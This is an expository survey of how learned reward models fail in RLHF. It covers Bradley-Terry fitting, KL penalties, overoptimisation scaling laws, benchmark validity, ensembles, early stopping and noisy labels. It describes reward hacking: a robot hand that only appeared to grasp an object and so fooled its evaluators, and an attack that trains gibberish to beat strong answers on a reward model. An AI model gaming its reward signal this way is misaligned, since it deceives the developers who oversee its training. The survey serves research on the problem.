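# Failure modes of learned reward models in preference-based training

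## How a reward model is trained and used

A reward model is a neural network that scores the output of another AI system. Developers train it on judgments, usually of the form "this answer is better than that one", and then use its scores to train a second model, the policy, which writes the answers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one of several stages of training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the training that follows a language model's initial training into three parts. In instruction tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. Preference tuning adjusts style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the result, such as the answer to a mathematics problem.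 Developers use reward models mainly in preference tuning, where no program can check the result.

### Why a learned reward stands in for people

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every attempt. When *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set out the modern version of the method, such systems needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could pay a person to watch. Writing the reward by hand also fails, because nobody knows how to express "scramble an egg" as a formula over a robot's sensor readings, and a rough formula tends to produce behavior that satisfies the formula but not the intended task. People can still recognize a well-scrambled egg, so Christiano and colleagues fitted a network to a small number of human comparisons and used it to supply the reward for the rest of the training.

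The experiments used Atari games and simulated robots. As the policy acted, the system cut its behavior into clips of one or two seconds and sent pairs of clips to contractors, who picked the better clip, declared a tie or passed. A reward network learned to predict their choices while the policy learned to maximize the predicted reward. These steps ran at the same time, so new labels kept arriving as the policy's behavior changed. People rated less than 1 percent of what the policy did. With 700 comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as when trained on the true reward. The Atari results, with 5,500 comparisons, were more mixed.

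OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the announcement that accompanied the paper, reports that training a policy to do a backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of one person's time, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, which produced a clumsier flip. They estimated that an Atari run cost about $36 in labor and $25 in computing, so human feedback was no longer prohibitively expensive.

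### From sampled answers to a reward model

For language models, labelers compare text instead of clips. Developers take a model that already follows instructions and have it write two answers to each prompt. A labeler marks the better one, which creates a preference label. Developers then train the reward model on a few thousand to a few hundred thousand of these labels.

The usual design is a scalar reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Engineers start with a pretrained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with a linear layer that turns the model's last internal state into a score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a size range of 350 million to about 70 billion parameters. Scoring takes a single pass through the network at any size. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) is a recent large example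 built on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Its developers tried longer training schedules and found that one pass over the human preference data worked best.

Labels are comparisons and the network outputs single scores, so something has to connect the two. That is the job of the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952. For a prompt x and answers A and B with rewards r(x, A) and r(x, B), it sets

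P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.37) = 0.73, so the model predicts that a labeler will choose A 73 percent of the time. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction, and equal scores give 50 percent.

Training adjusts the network so that the labels it has seen become as probable as possible. The loss, in the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state it, is the average over all labeled pairs of

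−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)).

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the label is A and 1.31 if it is B. The size of each correction equals the probability the network assigned to the other label, so a surprising label moves the scores more than an expected one. This is ordinary logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two answers' rewards measures expected agreement among labelers, not how much better one answer is. A gap of 1 means that about 27 labelers in 100 would choose the lower-scored answer. Fixing a typo that everyone notices can therefore produce a larger gap than making a deep improvement that labelers disagree about. Bradley-Terry also handles labeling mistakes poorly. At a gap of 5, it predicts less than a 1 percent chance of the opposite choice, so one careless click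 on an obvious pair counts as strong evidence against a large gap. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, however clear the choice.

Using the formula does not require believing that human values really are one number, and *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the formula as a local approximation. The approximation is rough. A theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern justifies a single utility score for anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms, such as transitivity (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), but the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists ways labelers violate them: preferences drift during labeling, depend on framing, sometimes form cycles, and have many dimensions that the score reduces to one. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) reports that early reward models for language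 agreed with held-out human labels only 60 to 75 percent of the time.

### Training the policy against the score

With the reward model fixed, the policy writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this process would carry the policy toward text unlike anything the labelers saw, where the scores mean little. The standard objective therefore includes a penalty for distance from the starting model. Writing π for the policy and π₀ for the starting model, training maximizes

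E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β controls how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty also keeps answers varied, since without it the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring responses.

This objective has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

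where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, the best policy takes the starting model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by the exponential of the reward over β. Take the two answers with scores 2 and 1 again, and let the starting model write them equally often. At β = 1 the odds become 2.7 to 1, which is the same 73 percent as before. At β = 0.1 they become about 22,000 to 1. Now suppose that half of the gap was a mistake of the reward model. At β = 0.1 the mistake alone multiplies the odds by almost 150. Real training runs stop well short of this optimum, but they head toward it, and a weak penalty turns modest scoring errors into near-certain behavior. Pushing further until true quality falls is overoptimization, the subject of the next section.

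Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the labeled pairs without a separate reward model. DPO solves the equation above for the reward and substitutes the result into the Bradley-Terry loss. The trained policy then contains an implicit reward, equal to β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and the starting model's, up to a constant for each prompt.

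### What the comparisons leave open

Labelers compare answers to the same prompt. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to one prompt leaves the differences between those scores unchanged, so no comparison can reveal the change. For any function C of the prompt, r(x, y) and r(x, y) + C(x) fit the preference data equally well, however much data there is. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out this kind of ambiguity for several sources of feedback in the limit of infinite data. It proposes that the ambiguity is harmless if every reward function compatible with the data leads to the same result in the intended use.

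In the standard pipeline, adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt does not change the optimal policy, as Rafailov and colleagues prove. The constant multiplies every answer's weight by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are divided by Z(x). It does cause problems when someone compares raw scores across prompts, since a score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another do not show which answer is better. It also causes problems when someone applies a nonlinear function to the scores before training.

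The policy does depend on the spacing of the scores within a prompt. Any increasing transformation of the rewards preserves the ranking of answers, but it can change the trained policy a great deal. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, give an example with two good answers, one that beats a reference answer 99 percent of the time and another that beats it 99.9 percent of the time. A reader would hardly notice the difference. With raw Bradley-Terry rewards and β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the second answer over the first by about 10. If the developers subtract the reference answer's reward and take the log-sigmoid of the result, the factor drops to about 1.01. This transformation flattens the reward for answers that are already good, which directs training toward the poor ones and reduces the gain from exploiting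 small errors at the top of the scale.

Flattening a reward model's scores can also slow training, even when the rankings stay correct. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a strong reward model as the measure of true quality and built a copy that ranked every pair of answers the same way but gave them scores that were closer together. With all rewards on a common scale, the copy had an accuracy of 1.000 and a variance of 0.111 over the answers of a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, compared with 0.256 for the original. The policy improved much more slowly under this copy than under learned reward models that ranked only about two thirds of the policy's own answer pairs correctly but spread their scores more widely. When all likely answers receive nearly the same score, the gradient used to update the policy is close to zero. Razin and colleagues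 prove a lower bound on training time that grows with the inverse cube root of the variance, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the bound tenfold.

Their result covers fairly short training runs. In longer runs, the less accurate reward models lost their lead because true quality leveled off sooner and could fall. Accuracy is enough for best-of-n, which samples n answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the highest-scoring one. Only the order of the scores matters there, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. The accuracy figure that most reward-model benchmarks report omits much of what matters for reinforcement learning.

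### Scalar and generative reward models

A generative reward model keeps the language model's ability to write. It writes a judgment, and the training code extracts the reward from that text. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), finds that in some reasoning tasks generative models usually beat scalar ones built on the same base model, especially at picking the best of several answers. Generative models take longer per judgment. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) is one attempt to combine the two kinds.

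Engineers can also inspect written judgments. *SHE* (2025) tested a scalar and a generative reward model in one pipeline for judging search results in online shopping. The reasons behind the scalar model's scores could not be identified, which made problems harder to diagnose. The generative model performed only slightly better, raising the main accuracy measure from 77.04 to 77.66, compared with 77.31 for the scalar model.

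A more accurate judge does not reliably produce a better policy, however. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) compared two kinds of generative judge on creative writing. Answer-only judges read two stories and output a single letter for the better one, while thinking judges write out their reasoning first. At every size, the thinking judges were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs. They then used both kinds to train policies with an online form of DPO, in which the current policy keeps writing new pairs for the judge to label. The answer-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. With judge and policy both at 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with the thinking judge rose to a rating of 803 and then fell to 501, while the one trained with the answer-only judge peaked at 961.

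The thinking judges were trained by reinforcement learning and the answer-only judges by imitation, so the written reasoning may not be the cause of the difference. The ratings also come from another learned model, and a smaller check with a different learned judge was inconclusive. The experiment still shows that accuracy on a fixed test set can favor the worse reward model, here for generative models as in Razin's work for scalar ones, but it does not establish that reasoning harms a judge. The visible reasoning is also not guaranteed to be an honest explanation of the verdict, because the thinking judges were rewarded for correct verdicts regardless of the reasoning that preceded them.

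### Human labels and AI labels

The labels often come from an LLM judge, a language model instructed to compare or grade answers. It can label far more pairs than a team of contractors. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues described an existing line of work in which people supplied only a written rubric and a language model did the labeling.

In the creative-writing experiment, human preferences reached the policy through two other models. Readers on Reddit voted on stories, and a 32-billion-parameter evaluator learned to predict which of two stories had more votes, reaching 79 percent agreement on pairs it had not seen. The evaluator then relabeled story pairs for the smaller judges. The 4-billion-parameter thinking judge matched the evaluator's verdicts 83 percent of the time. If the two models' errors were independent, the small judge would agree with the original readers on about 69 percent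 of pairs. The errors probably are not independent, since all the models belong to one family, and shared errors are harder to notice because the judge and the evaluator agree on them. Human labels are also unreliable, and a later section discusses this together with the unreliability of AI judges.

### Where error can enter

A workshop survey, *Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and other Sequence Models*, sorts the problems into misspecified models, ambiguous preferences and rewards that generalize wrongly. All three concern the preference data and the network fitted to it. Sorting by the stage at which the error arises is more useful for the cases in the following sections. The 2017 experiments already include examples.

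Labels are the earliest source of failure. In one task, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it moved between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. The evaluators saw only the video and approved. A reward model that predicts such approval perfectly will reward the trick, so fitting the model more closely to the labels would not have helped. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth.

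The fitted model can also fail when every label is correct. Christiano and colleagues tested a variant of their method on Atari games, collecting all the labels at the start of training. A program generated the labels from the game's true score, so they contained no human errors. The reward network still captured only part of the goal, because its examples came from an early policy that played differently from the later one. In Pong, the trained policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but never to score, and it repeated the same volley endlessly. When labels arrived throughout training, the same method performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on Pong.

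Optimizing a policy against the reward model adds further errors, because the policy learns to give answers that the model scores too highly. This is called reward hacking, and *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) documented cases of it.

Later updates are the easiest stage to overlook. Developers retrain the policy, add a new reward signal, or reuse an old reward model with a new base model, and each change moves the policy's answers away from those on which someone last checked the reward model's scores. Even an unchanged reward model can stop being useful when the policy changes. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models against the same four public reward models, which reward model gave the best result depended on the starting policy.

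## Optimizing too hard against a reward model

Training against a reward model usually improves a policy at first and later makes it worse. Finding the turning point requires measuring true quality repeatedly, and human ratings cost too much to collect that often. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of answers and optimized policies against the smaller models. They could then score any policy with both the large model and the small one, and see where the two scores diverged.

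### A large model in place of the labelers

The large model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained language models on human preferences. Its score served as the reference reward. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. In each of 100,000 pairs, the researchers labeled the answer with the higher reference score as preferred, and they held back 10 percent of the pairs for testing. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero and scaled the reference score so that one unit equaled one standard deviation.

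Most experiments used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues optimized it with best-of-n and with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for this kind of training. For best-of-n, the KL divergence from the starting policy has an exact formula, log n − (n − 1)/n. Choosing among 1,000 answers gives a KL of about 5.9, and choosing among 60,000 gives about 10.

One test prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy gave its highest score to "A sponge". Among 100, it scored a sentence about a tornado highest. The proxy score of the top answer rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the reference score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Among 30,000, the top answer was a sentence about potholes, with a reference score of 0.55. Scores on single prompts are this erratic, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

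### The two curves and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. The reference reward R then follows

R(d) = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficient a sets the early gain and b sets how fast the gain erodes. Both depend on the reward model and the optimization method. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The second formula cannot be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted worse.

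The peak is where the slope is zero. The slope is a − 2bd for best-of-n and a − b·log d − b for reinforcement learning. The example values below are invented because the paper shows its coefficients only in charts.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Peak at d = | a / 2b | e^(a/b − 1) |
| Reward at the peak | a² / 4b | b · e^(a/b − 1) |
| Reward back to zero at d = | a / b | e^(a/b) |
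| Example values | a = 1, b = 0.25 | a = 1, b = 0.4 |
| Peak in the example | d = 2, KL = 4, R = 1.0 | d = 4.5, KL = 20, R = 1.8 |

In the best-of-n example, quality is highest when the proxy selects from roughly 150 answers. The gain falls to zero at a KL of 16, which would take about 24 million answers. In the reinforcement learning example, the gain falls to zero at a KL of about 148. Both this point and the peak depend exponentially on a/b, so small changes in b matter more than in the best-of-n example. Cutting b by a tenth moves the best-of-n peak from a KL of 4 to 4.9, and the reinforcement learning peak from 20 to 35.

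Reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or the same amount of overoptimization, so KL is a poor way to compare the two methods. They look more alike in a plot of reference reward against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between the two rewards and reaches a higher peak reference reward.

The reinforcement learning curve also describes methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to DPO-style training, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the reference. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the curve did, so the data are stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than that the curve contains a logarithm. Rubrics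 produce the same divergence, as a later section describes.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies did better. In the reinforcement learning runs, the same value of *a* fit every proxy size, while *b* fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so the peak came later and was higher for larger proxies.

More data helped too, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the proxies substantially, while making four passes over the same comparisons was no better than making one. Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how a and b change with the amount of data.

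Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose such a rule. They repeated the design with newer models: a 70-billion-parameter reference, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theoretical model, answer qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget K, no policy can gain more than

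σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term limits the gain when the policy stays close to its starting point, and the second when the labels run out of information. A KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data. Beyond that, further optimization has no more information to draw on and risks exploiting errors.

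In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, the best achievable reference reward did grow about as fast as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this form explained 99.2 percent of the variance, compared with 57.1 percent for growth proportional to M. Plain log M explained 99.0 percent, and the two logarithmic forms were statistically distinguishable only for the larger proxies. Under either form, returns diminish steeply. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4. The pattern persisted when random noise flipped a third of the labels, though the next section reports on best-of-n with labels corrupted in other ways. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates reinforcement learning, without training any policies.

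Policy size had surprisingly little effect on overoptimization, though Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gained less because it started from a better position, but its reference reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and reference reward was nearly identical.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (Gao et al.) also casts doubt on the standard practice of using a KL penalty. The penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL, but the reference reward at that KL stayed the same. The penalty therefore had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao et al. caution that this finding may depend heavily on the training settings, and they left the penalty out of their other runs.

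### Why held-out accuracy does not protect

In *Lecture 9* of the RLHF Book course, Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy gets better at earning the proxy reward, even on new prompts, but that reward no longer matches what people want. Testing the reward model on more labels of the same kind does not reveal this mismatch.

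Random error in the scores cannot explain the decline by itself. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed around zero. The expected quality of an answer with proxy score s is then s · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)). If the two variances are equal, expected quality rises by half as much as the proxy score. Expected quality always rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the proxy learns to reward length, and the policy then writes answers far longer than any in the training data.

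*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Lukas Fluri and five co-authors, 2025) formalizes this concern by defining when a training distribution is safe. Regret is a policy's shortfall from the best possible policy, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a given error threshold ε and regret limit L, a distribution is safe if every reward model with average error below ε on it leads to a policy with regret below L. Any distribution that covers all possible answers is safe for a small enough ε. However, the paper's proof requires an ε that shrinks in proportion to the probability of the rarest case, which is extremely small for language.

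The result reverses when ε is fixed in advance. A training distribution is then unsafe if some bad policy's answers make up less than ε of it. Fluri's example is a chatbot that gives harmful answers with every space replaced by a cat emoji. Suppose such answers make up one in a thousand training examples, and a reward model gives them the highest score instead of the lowest but is right about everything else. Its average error is 0.1 percent of the reward range. These answers would be just as rare in a held-out test set from the same source. Collecting different data only changes which answers are rare. At ε = 1 percent, a hundred bad policies with no answers in common make every distribution unsafe, because they cannot all have more than 1 percent of the data.

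The paper proves a similar theorem for RLHF with a KL penalty. The formula for the optimal policy in the previous section shows why. Suppose the starting model writes a particular answer once in a million attempts, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 2 points above everything else. At β = 0.1, that answer has a weight of 10⁻⁶ · e²⁰, or about 485, compared with 1 for all other answers combined, so the optimal policy writes it more than 99 percent of the time.

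These worst-case results show that a reward model with low error can still be harmful, but not how often ordinary training produces such a model. Fluri and his co-authors therefore call them weak evidence that current techniques are not ready for high-stakes use.

### When a KL penalty fails completely

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked what kind of error a KL penalty can guard against. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They write the proxy reward as true utility plus an error, and the answer depends on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential in t.

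If the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can get an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy and no gain in utility. It does this by behaving normally nearly all the time and occasionally producing an answer with an enormous error. Suppose the chance that the starting policy's reward exceeds t is 1/t³. A new policy that exceeds 1,000 in 1 percent of its answers raises the average reward by about 10 or more, at a KL of about 0.15. If it instead exceeds 1,000,000 in one answer out of 100,000, the average rises at least as much and the KL is only 0.0003. This fails with an exponential tail, because extreme answers are so rare in the starting policy that producing them often enough to raise the average this much requires a large KL.

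When errors are light-tailed and independent of utility, loosening the KL penalty raises utility without limit, provided utility has no upper bound. Kwa and colleagues therefore examined the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, on tens of thousands of sampled texts, and the distributions looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1 percent of answers would have raised reward by about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13.35.

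That leaves the decline in the Gao experiments unexplained, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that it occurs because the independence assumption fails. They give an example in which errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, yet optimization achieves nothing. In the example, quality is normally distributed, and the proxy scores very good and very bad answers exactly but middling ones with a lot of noise. The highest proxy scores then belong almost entirely to middling answers with large positive errors. They also leave open the possibility that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the public ones, or that a stronger search would find extreme scores in the public ones too.

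### Gibberish that outscores sensible answers

A stronger search found extreme scores on newer reward models. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to raise a target reward model's score, and let it produce text outside natural language. The training used only the scores, without access to the reward model's internals. The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. On 100 test prompts, GPT-5's answers averaged 17.48. Two versions of the attack averaged 33.64 and 43.78 with strings of code fragments, repeated tokens and words from several languages. In the second version, all 800 outputs scored higher than the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt.

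Random tokens averaged −3.42 and never beat GPT-5, so the reward model does not simply give high scores to nonsense. In the second version, outputs averaged −18.15 before training, which shows that the optimization found the patterns. In the first version, outputs cut off at 1,792 tokens scored about 7, while the full 2,048 tokens scored above 30. Checking only short samples would have missed the problem. A second reward model, built on Qwen3-8B, failed in the same way, with the attacks averaging 16.86 and 14.81, compared with 8.12 for GPT-5.

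This makes the worst-case theorems harder to dismiss, since a highly accurate reward model had errors larger than the whole range of scores for ordinary answers. But Zhang and colleagues switched the KL penalty off, so their result doesn't show that an ordinary training run would end in gibberish. The 133-token string that Kwa and colleagues found had a log-probability of about −1,340. At β = 0.1, a policy that always wrote something that unlikely would incur a penalty of about 134, several times the gibberish's reward advantage. The penalty protects much less against fluent text that is only slightly unusual, such as padding or flattery.

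### Whether benchmarks predict training results

By 2024, there was reason to doubt that accuracy on reward-model benchmarks predicted training results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse policies after RLHF.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts in six areas including factuality, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. Malik and colleagues also had each of 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers to questions from other benchmarks, and the results had a correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 scores. However, best-of-16 selection is mild optimization, with a KL divergence of about 1.8.

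Malik and colleagues also trained policies with PPO against 17 of the reward models. Very weak reward models produced weak policies, but all those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark produced similarly good ones, as long as the reward model and policy shared a base model and a training prompt distribution. When either differed, results dropped sharply, even for some of the top-scoring reward models. They recommend using a high-scoring reward model's training recipe on one's own base model instead of downloading the top-scoring model.

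*Nemotron-Cascade* also reports that reward models with higher RewardBench scores did not necessarily train better policies. Larger reward models did, and susceptibility to reward hacking mattered more than the benchmark score. The policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers when trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, but answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

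In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two generative reward models with nearly equal accuracy on RewardBench 2, Qwen3-14B (87.9 percent) and RRM-32B (88.5 percent). They used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B, the policy kept improving on tests of mathematics, coding, instruction following and general conversation, but with RRM-32B, its average on these tests collapsed.

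Lai and colleagues trace the difference to the written judgments. In one example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and the judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply but cites the reply's bulleted list as the reason. A policy trained on such verdicts can learn to add bullets. On RewardBench 2, the stated reason did not match the reference explanation in 36.7 percent of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 20.1 percent of Qwen3-14B's. Across the judges they tested, accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated 0.38 with the quality of the trained policy. When they counted a verdict as correct only if the reason also matched, the correlation was 0.92. The 0.92 correlation comes from a handful of judges, including several of the researchers' own, and they used Gemini 3 Pro both to write the reference explanations and to check whether the judges' reasons matched them.

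The plateau that Malik and colleagues found is compatible with the collapse in *R-Align*. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, while Lai and colleagues followed the policy past its peak. A benchmark can rule out poor reward models and help choose one for best-of-n, but nobody has shown that benchmark accuracy alone predicts how far a policy can safely train against a reward model.

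### The reference was also a model

One can object that Gao and colleagues measured a disagreement between two neural networks rather than a loss that people would notice. The bias could go in either direction. If the reference model shares errors with the proxy, it scores bad answers too highly, and true quality starts to fall before the reference scores do. If the reference model makes its own errors on strange text, part of the measured decline is not real. Gao and colleagues list the correlation between reward models as a reason the numbers might not transfer.

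Other ways of measuring over-optimization support the basic finding. Lambert describes an Anthropic experiment that split the preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter preference model on each half, and optimized a policy against one while scoring it with both. This design does not rely on a larger model to supply the labels. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that aligning a policy to one reward model did not improve its score under another trained on the same data. Both studies still scored policies with learned models, but the collapse in *R-Align* appeared in an average that included mathematics and coding tests, where answers can be checked. In the 2017 Atari experiments, the game's true score revealed the failure in Pong.

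Together, these results make a rise followed by a fall credible as a general pattern. They give less support for generalizing the position of the peak, which depends on coefficients from one family of models and one set of prompts. The design also cannot detect labelers' mistakes, because its labels are correct by definition. Gao and colleagues name this as its main limitation.

### Ensembles and early stopping

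If different reward models make different mistakes, combining several should make each mistake harder to exploit. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) introduced two cautious ways to combine them. One uses the lowest score from any model. The other subtracts a penalty that grows with the variance among the models' scores. If three models score an answer 3, 3 and 0, the average is 2 but the lowest score is 0, so under the first method the policy gains nothing from an answer that only two models overrate. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that these methods can reduce overoptimization substantially, especially when the labels are noisy.

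Ensembles cannot correct an error that all members share. If every member scores a padded answer 3, the combined score is also 3. Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seed with ensembles whose members were also pretrained separately. Both beat single reward models, and separate pretraining helped more, though it requires much more compute. Some kinds of reward hacking survived even then, because every member had learned similar error patterns from the data. An ensemble is therefore useful against errors that differ by chance between models, but it gives little protection against a flaw in the labels.

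Early stopping works regardless of where the error comes from, provided developers know when to stop. The proxy reward can't show them, since it keeps rising after the true reward peaks. They need an independent measure, such as fresh human ratings or a second reward model trained on separate data. The rule from Aouad and colleagues describes how the KL budget should grow with the data, but not what it should be for a particular model.

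When the location of the peak is uncertain, stopping too early is safer than stopping too late, because under both curves it loses less of the gain than overshooting by the same factor. Let x be the distance d at which training stops, divided by the distance of the peak. The share of the peak gain that remains is x(2 − x) for best-of-n and x(1 − log x) for reinforcement learning, whatever a and b are. Stopping at a quarter of the ideal KL, where x is one half, keeps 75 percent of the gain for best-of-n and 85 percent for reinforcement learning. Stopping at four times the ideal KL, where x is two, keeps none of the gain for best-of-n and 61 percent for reinforcement learning.

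Developers can raise the peak reference reward, which early stopping leaves unchanged, by collecting new labels on the current policy's answers and retraining the reward model before continuing. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same total distance d into k such rounds adds b · d · log k to the final reference reward. They assume, without testing it, that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances of the rounds sum to d. They expect the formula to break down once the rounds become too short.

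## Unreliable labels from people and from AI judges

Unlike in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the labels in ordinary training come from people or LLM judges, and both make mistakes. Wu (2026) studied these mistakes in *Aligning to Illusions* with three experiments, one each on human annotators, LLM judges, and reward models trained with deliberately corrupted labels. All three used HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of about 169,000 pairs of chatbot answers with human preference labels.

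### Annotators who missed a swapped choice

Wu recruited 50 people through the online platform Prolific. Each person picked the better answer in 20 pairs. After half of these choices, a new page showed the selected answer alone and asked for a written reason. On four trials per person, the page instead presented the rejected answer as the participant's choice. Participants objected in only 18 of the 200 swapped trials, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One participant had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised its accuracy.

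Psychologists call this effect choice blindness. In the original experiment, which used photographs of faces, people missed 87 percent of the swaps, close to the 91 percent that Wu found.

Based on this experiment, asking annotators to explain their recorded choices would probably catch few labels reversed by a software fault, although Wu's page showed only one answer and professional platforms often keep both on screen. The 91 percent is not an error rate for labels, because a labeling platform records the choice when the annotator clicks, and normally nobody swaps it afterward. Missing a swap also doesn't show that the original choice was arbitrary. In 35 percent of the swapped trials, the written reason fitted the answer the participant had chosen, compared with 21 percent where it fitted the substitute. Most of the other reasons were too vague to match to either.

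### How often labelers agree

Having people label the same comparisons again gives more direct evidence about label quality. Wu's participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels on 56.1 percent of pairs, where coin flips would give 50 percent. Anthropic's researchers had agreed with the dataset's crowdworkers about 63 percent of the time. In *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), two team members judged the same 50 comparisons for each of two tasks. They agreed on 80 percent for helpfulness but only 60 percent for summaries. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.58 for helpfulness and 0.21 for summaries. With 50 comparisons per task, both percentages are uncertain by more than 10 points in either direction.

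If every pair has one correct label and two labelers err independently at the same rate, 63 percent agreement means that each is wrong on about a quarter of the pairs, and 80 percent agreement means that each is wrong on about 11 percent. Wu estimates the existing noise in HH-RLHF at 10 to 15 percent, which is lower than the error rate implied by 63 percent agreement.

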